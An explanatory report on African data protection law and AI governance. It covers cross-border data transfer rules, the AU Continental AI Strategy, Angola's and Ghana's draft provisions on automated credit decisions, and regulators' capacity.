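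Under certification, an independent body checks that the recipient meets set privacy standards. King'ori found no working scheme for transfers in any African country. Seychelles recognizes certification in its 2023 Act, and Nigeria has announced plans to join the Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, an international certification system.

Finally, most laws have exceptions, known as derogations, such as when a customer consents or a contract requires the transfer. They suit a single payment abroad better than a daily transfer of all a company's records, and regulators have given little guidance on their limits.

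### A lender in Nairobi

Suppose a lender in Nairobi wants to pool customer records from Nigeria, Rwanda and Ivory Coast to build one credit-scoring model. The AU's Continental AI Strategy calls for data sharing, but the lender still has to comply with the law of each country the records leave. An annex to King'ori's brief compares these laws.

Nigeria would probably be the easiest. The lender needs one of the grounds in the Nigerian Act, such as a contract that secures adequate protection, and must tell customers about the transfer. The Act does not generally require advance approval, but the regulator can make rules that oblige companies to report and justify their safeguards.

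In Rwanda, the lender must list the destination countries when it registers and obtain a certificate to store the records abroad. It also needs the regulator's authorization for the transfer, which requires proof of appropriate safeguards. It must have a written contract with the recipient, which Rwanda's standard clauses would help with. A person who transfers data illegally faces one to three years in prison and a fine.

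Ivory Coast also requires authorization for all but some exempt kinds of processing. If the regulator does not answer within a month, the law treats its silence as a refusal. Fines for companies can reach 500 million CFA francs or 5% of annual turnover.

Kenyan law applies once the records reach Nairobi. If the lender later sends a combined file to its office in Kigali, that is a new transfer and also needs a ground under Kenya's Act.

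The continental and regional texts hardly help. Rwanda and Ivory Coast have ratified the Malabo Convention, while Nigeria has only signed it and Kenya had done neither by July 2024. The treaty has no rule for transfers between the countries that ratify it, so ratification by all four would not solve the problem. Kenya and Rwanda belong to the EAC, whose framework does not mention transfers. The ECOWAS act binds both Nigeria and Ivory Coast, but the lender needs advance approval in Ivory Coast and generally does not in Nigeria.

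### Competing proposals

King'ori recommends ways to make national laws work together. Under mutual recognition, countries with equivalent protections would let data flow between them. The AU would publish its own standard contract clauses, and the RECs would run trials of cross-border data sharing and regional certification that could later expand to the whole continent. She also wants governments to review the economic effects of localization rules, and continental courts to hear disputes over transfers.

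With the AU clauses, the Nairobi lender could replace three separate contracts, but it would still need approval in Rwanda and Ivory Coast unless those countries dropped the requirement. Mutual recognition could remove more of the work, but governments would first have to agree on which laws are equivalent, and much the same judgment has caused trouble with adequacy. The trials would depend on the RECs, and King'ori found that their earlier frameworks had little influence. Customers would gain most from her proposal on disputes, because a Rwandan borrower whose records leak in Nairobi needs somewhere to complain.

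Regulators may be able to cooperate without waiting for new treaties. King'ori recommends that they review each other's practices through the Network of African Data Protection Authorities. The network admitted The Gambia's new Information Commission as a full member in 2026, according to The Point's *Info Commission attains full NADPA-RAPDP membership* (2026).

Others want a single set of rules. Akintolu, in *Evaluating data privacy across Africa*, proposes a framework inspired by the GDPR, with central enforcement, to cut the cost of complying with many different laws. Salami argues that this cost will hold back free trade, and defines harmonization as one data protection law for the continent. But the GDPR is a poor precedent for central enforcement because national regulators do most of the enforcing. It also depends on the EU's power to pass laws that apply directly in member states.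 The AU has no comparable power, and at most about 20 countries have ratified the Malabo Convention in the 12 years since its adoption.

Alignment may be easier one sector at a time. In October 2026, AU member states validated a common framework for health data, which would guide national laws and support data sharing for disease surveillance, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). The framework still has to go through the AU's policy process.

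Legal differences may also matter less than they seem. *Cross-border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa*, a thesis that compares Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, attributes the differences mainly to regulators' capacity, their methods and the order in which countries put their rules into practice. It finds no deep legal conflict and argues that countries need compatible laws, not identical ones. If that is right, better-funded regulators might help data move across borders more than another model law would. But the thesis might have found more conflict if it had included Rwanda, which has a local storage rule, or Ivory Coast.

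Even for those two countries, the statutes do not show how restrictive the rules are in practice. If the Ivorian regulator approves most applications within a month, the lender faces some paperwork and a short delay, but if it seldom answers, the rule on silence amounts to a ban. To find out, researchers would need the regulator's records of applications, decisions and waiting times.

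## Using data protection law to govern AI

In July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council approved the Continental AI Strategy, which gives governments non-binding guidance. Akana and King'ori argued in their analysis of the strategy that data protection law would play a key role in how African states regulate AI.

### The Continental AI Strategy

The strategy gives governments five governance activities:

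1. Apply the laws they already have, and amend them where they fail to deal with harms from AI.
2. Look for remaining gaps, such as missing standards for the AI systems that public bodies buy.
3. Write national AI strategies after open consultation.
4. Introduce impact assessments and independent review of AI systems.
5. Support African-led research into new risks and into whether the rules work.

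Existing laws are the starting point for regulating AI because most African countries have at least some of them. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) calls putting them fully into effect "a crucial first step". It lists nine kinds of law, including consumer protection, competition and cybersecurity, and does not rank data protection above the others. Akana and King'ori give data protection more weight. Some data protection laws already restrict automated decisions, which supports this emphasis, but Akana and King'ori also write for an organization that specializes in privacy.

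The strategy also aims to give AI developers far more African data by encouraging national and regional data pools, open government data and easier transfers between African countries. Data protection law is supposed to both restrain AI and help supply it with data. The Future of Privacy Forum's later survey of reforms mentions a theory that reconciles the two aims, in which good data protection makes responsible local data collection possible. The survey cites policy documents for this theory but gives no example of a dataset that exists because of a privacy law.

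The timetable runs to 2030. Governments were to use 2025 and 2026 to write national strategies, raise money and set up advisory boards. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. Akana and King'ori warned that fragmented rules could persist throughout, because countries differ in their privacy procedures, security safeguards and transparency requirements.

### National strategies since 2024

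In 2024 Akana and King'ori listed six countries with national AI strategies (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Nigeria and Senegal) and one, Rwanda, with a national AI policy. Eight more countries were working on theirs. Benin expected to govern AI mostly by updating its existing rules and institutions, an approach similar to the strategy's first activity.

The number has since grown. Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, writing in allAfrica (2026), counted more than a dozen African states with an AI policy of some kind by June 2026. Kenya is one of the eight that finished. Libya and Zimbabwe were not on the 2024 list. Libya's Government of National Unity has announced a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and an ethics charter (Whitehead 2026, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*). Zimbabwe has a strategy for the same years, and its Cabinet approved a charter of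 ethical principles in November (Whitehead 2026, *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). Rwanda has gone further and approved a national agency for AI (Whitehead 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*).

This is roughly what the first phase of the timetable called for, though strategies and charters do not bind companies.

### The case for data protection law

Data protection law arguably already governs AI. Many AI systems use personal data, either to train a model or to make a decision about someone, so the law's rules on lawful grounds, purpose and security apply to them. Many data protection laws also limit automated decisions, and most countries with such a law have a regulator that can investigate. A government with a data protection law can therefore enforce these rules before it passes an AI act.

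The last part of the argument is that African countries have few other laws for governing AI. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) survey, which TechCabal dates to March 2026, found no African law specific to high-risk AI. TechCabal reported that FPF calls the use of data protection law a "backdoor" to AI regulation, but the word does not appear in the survey. It also poorly describes a practice that the African Union openly recommends. TechCabal lists South Africa among the seven countries surveyed, but the survey covers Ghana instead.

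The finding still appears to hold in early December 2026. A Kenyan Senate committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed with the country's AI Bill, saying that legislation should wait for a national policy (Whitehead 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). South Africa had published a draft AI policy by April, and *South Africa's Draft national AI policy* (Whitehead 2026) called it a turning point for organizations that use AI. By November officials were redrafting it, and they told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to discuss the new version (Whitehead 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). The finding is less certain for Egypt, Ethiopia, Morocco and Nigeria, which also have proposals.

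Data protection laws are still spreading. The Gambia's personal data bill received assent on July 15, 2026, according to the National Assembly of The Gambia (2026).

### Angola's draft

Angola's data protection agency published a draft revision of the country's 2011 law in March 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum singles out the draft because it has a section on AI, which goes beyond the general rule on automated decisions in other African laws.

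Article 23 deals with credit scoring. A lender would need consent to process data about a person's credit and solvency. People could refuse a fully automated evaluation that might profile them negatively. The lender would have to explain the algorithm and the criteria it used. If it refused someone because of a credit report, it would have to say so, provide the report and identify its source.

Article 33, the general rule, covers decisions with legal effects that rest on automated or "semi-automated" processing, with exceptions for contracts and explicit consent. Where an exception applies, the company must still explain its criteria and procedures, though it can protect trade secrets. Article 37 lets people ask for an explanation of an AI system's decision or prediction, challenge it and demand that a human take part. Other articles ban AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities and require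 operators to manage their data in ways that prevent discrimination.

FPF presents Article 23 as a response to problems specific to Angola, but also notes that the European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. These points are compatible because Angola had its own reasons to address a subject the EU had already covered. Lending was one of the earliest uses of AI in Africa and has caused many complaints there.

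Article 82 could affect AI developers most. It would criminalize scraping, copying or transferring personal data without legal authority or the person's consent, whatever the purpose. Penalties would double for offenders seeking financial gain, so a company that collected web pages to train a commercial model would probably face the higher penalty. According to FPF's summary, an academic who scraped the same pages would also commit an offense.

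Angola is both revising its data protection law and drafting a separate AI law, although FPF contrasts its choice to revise with other countries' plans for a separate AI act. Oloyede and Adaramola's *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft that would create an AI authority and make developers and providers liable for harm regardless of fault. It would also let developers train models on material protected by intellectual property law without permission, within limits and if they identify the source. This exception does not appear to extend to personal data, so a developer could be allowed to copy an article under the AI law but commit a crime under the data protection law by copying the names in it.

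Neither draft appears to have become law. The law firm CMS says the consultation on the data protection draft closed on April 17, 2025, and lists approval as pending. allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reports that Angola's parliament rejected a different data protection bill in June 2026, an opposition proposal to open up voter data.

### Ghana's bill

Ghana's Ministry of Communication introduced the *Data Protection Bill, 2025* in October 2025 to replace the country's 2012 Act. The bill would regulate all "emerging technologies" that process personal data, including AI. Under section 53, technology-driven decisions that affect people would have to be "explainable, contestable, and subject to human oversight". Systems in finance, health and other critical sectors would also need audits "bi-annually", which could mean twice a year or every two years.

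Section 65 lets a person demand that a significant decision not rest on automated processing alone. If a company has already made such a decision automatically, it must tell the person, who then has 21 days to ask it to reconsider. The definition of automated processing is strangely broad and includes spam filters and automatically generated invoices. The exceptions are also broad. The most important one, which the Future of Privacy Forum does not mention, covers decisions made while considering whether to enter into a contract with the person.

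The bill also declares that personal data remain the property of the person they describe. Companies are only custodians, and may use the data for purposes that the person has explicitly consented to or that the law permits. FPF expects this to have significant implications for AI development. The effect may be smaller than the word "property" suggests, because Section 46 gives people no right to be paid, and a company whose use the law permits does not need the owner's agreement. Section 40 also treats the reuse of publicly available data as compatible with the purpose they were first collected for. A developer who scraped public profiles would still need a lawful ground, but would have a much easier case in Ghana than under Angola's Article 82. If both proposals passed, they would add to the fragmentation that Akana and King'ori warned about.

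FPF thought Ghana could adopt the bill as early as 2026. Marfo's *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the minister said in late February that the government was still developing it. On December 1, The New Statesman's *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026) reported that six members of parliament wanted to amend the 2012 Act, which implies the Act is still in force.

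Ghana is also preparing a separate law on AI. The ministry's *Emerging Technologies Bill, 2025* has sections on bias, risk management and human oversight. In November 2025, the minister said the bill would go to Parliament after consultation and Cabinet approval (Citi Newsroom, 2025). *Ghana Reviews Draft Bills to Strengthen Digital Laws*, an undated report by the Telecoms Chamber, Ghana's telecoms industry body, describes the minister's review of ten Cabinet memoranda on digital bills.

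### One refused loan

Suppose both proposals have become law, and a lender's scoring model refuses the shopkeeper from the earlier loan example.

In Angola, the general right in Article 33 might not help her. The lender could say that it needed an automated decision to offer her a contract. It could also rely on her consent, which might take only a second box on a form, since Article 23 already requires the lender to ask for consent to use her credit data. She would then depend on the specific rights in Articles 23 and 37. FPF's summary lists no such exceptions to those rights, but a court would have to decide whether the exceptions in Article 33 limit them as well.

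In Ghana, section 65 would not apply, because the lender was deciding whether to enter into a contract with the applicant. She could still rely on section 53, which has no exception for contracts, but it has no procedure for requesting a human review and no deadline for giving one. She could complain to the lender and then to the regulator, which would have to work out what "contestable" requires.

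| The shopkeeper's question | Angola's draft | Ghana's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Can she refuse a decision made by machine alone? | Probably, under the credit-scoring rule | Not under section 65 |
| Can she find out why the lender refused her? | Yes, including the criteria and any credit report | Yes, unless the logic is a trade secret |
| Can she have a person look at her case? | Yes, under Article 37 | Perhaps, under section 53 |
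| Does it matter if a clerk clicks "approve" on each refusal? | Less, because the general rule covers semi-automated decisions | Yes for the right to an explanation, but probably not for section 53 |

Angola's draft would help her more, mainly because it includes a rule for credit. Nigeria's existing Act falls between the two, since it allows automated decisions for contracts but keeps the right to human intervention.

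Even a full explanation of a decision might not reveal bias. TechCabal describes a July 2025 study that audited ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa and found consistent bias against small businesses led by women. One Nigerian lender's approval rate was 23% lower for women, although they had a better repayment record than men. A woman who learned how that lender had computed her score would still not know how it treated other women. To find this kind of bias, somebody has to compare results across groups. Ghana's audits might do this, depending on what the auditors must measure.

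### Regulators' decisions

King'ori's surveys cite only a few cases in which African regulators dealt with AI. Senegal's data protection commission rejected an application to use facial recognition to record workplace attendance and told the employer to find a less intrusive method. Mauritius's regulator published a data protection guide for health data and AI. Akana and King'ori also mention earlier administrative actions against facial recognition in Senegal and Morocco, though the Senegalese action may be the workplace case.

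The attendance decision is good evidence that a regulator can stop an AI system without an AI act. The commission applied an ordinary data protection test, asking whether the employer could reach its goal with less intrusive data. A sign-in sheet or a card would presumably have been enough, so the commission did not need to know whether the software was accurate. It did know about the system, because the employer had applied for permission. A regulator is in a weaker position where the law lets companies start without asking, because it must first find out that the system exists.

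Facial recognition is the easiest kind of AI for these regulators to address, since a face is plainly personal data and most laws treat biometric data as sensitive. None of the cited decisions examines how a model reaches its results, and the Mauritian guide is advisory. Akana and King'ori acknowledged in 2024 that there were few AI-specific actions to examine. The statutes give good support to the claim that data protection law governs AI, but only a few cases outside digital lending show regulators applying it that way.

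### Harms that data protection law misses

Some harmful AI systems use no personal data. A model trained on soil and weather records could give thousands of farmers bad advice. A chatbot could spread false information about how to vote without naming anyone. The Continental AI Strategy identifies gaps that privacy rules would not fill, such as labor protections for gig workers and the approval of AI as a medical device.

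Angola's second draft shows what data protection law leaves out, since some of its rules could apply to an AI system that has never processed personal data. According to Oloyede and Adaramola, the draft would require developers to carry liability insurance, put hidden identifiers in AI-generated content and report serious incidents. It would stop employers from dismissing workers based solely on an AI system's output. It also has a "Critical AI" category for systems that run essential infrastructure or significantly affect people's rights.

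FPF's survey partly supports this criticism. It reports doubts in some national AI strategies about whether rules on automated decisions are enough, and notes that South Africa considered an AI act to complement its data protection law. King'ori's position is therefore compatible with new legislation. Yilma and Mutung'u are more concerned about the form of that legislation, and argue in their allAfrica piece that copying the European model will not work in Africa. Angola's AI draft borrows its risk-based categories from that model.

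Any law also needs a regulator that can apply it. King'ori told TechCabal that "the institutional maturity of most of these regulators is still quite young". Angola has the most detailed AI provisions in the survey, but Pinto and Herrera Masó's *Desafios actuais da protecção de dados pessoais em Angola* finds that its regulator lacks autonomy, adequate technology and qualified staff. A lender there could submit a correct description of its algorithm that nobody at the agency is able to check. Oloyede and Adaramola add that the agency would have to coordinate with the new AI authority and avoid disputes over which is in charge.

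Governments can also exempt themselves from data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Ghana's bill drops the 2012 Act's requirement for a ministerial certificate before anyone can rely on the national security exemption. That would make it easier for a security agency to use facial recognition on a crowd than for an employer to use it on staff.

### The risks she discusses

King'ori writes mostly about AI harms that people already experience: biased or unexplained decisions, intrusive surveillance and the misuse of personal data. She and Akana also report the African Union's concerns about widening inequality and the loss of culture and identity.

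Neither the 2024 analysis nor the survey discusses catastrophic risks, such as people using AI to cause mass deaths or losing control of it. This is partly because King'ori's subject is data protection law. Someone might use an AI model to attack a power grid and do enormous damage without breaking any data protection rule.

The African Union's strategy covers AI safety and security risks more fully than Akana and King'ori's account of it suggests. In it, the Union warns about AI in critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and military systems that wrongly predict a conflict and so lead both sides to escalate. It also calls for research into long-term risks, an expert group on peace and security, and a center of excellence on AI safety. The only similar proposal Akana and King'ori mention is an ethics board to review research groups' plans for novel, large-scale AI systems. Angola's AI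 draft is more concrete, since it would require annual security assessments of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, once they pass a threshold, such as a set amount of computing power.
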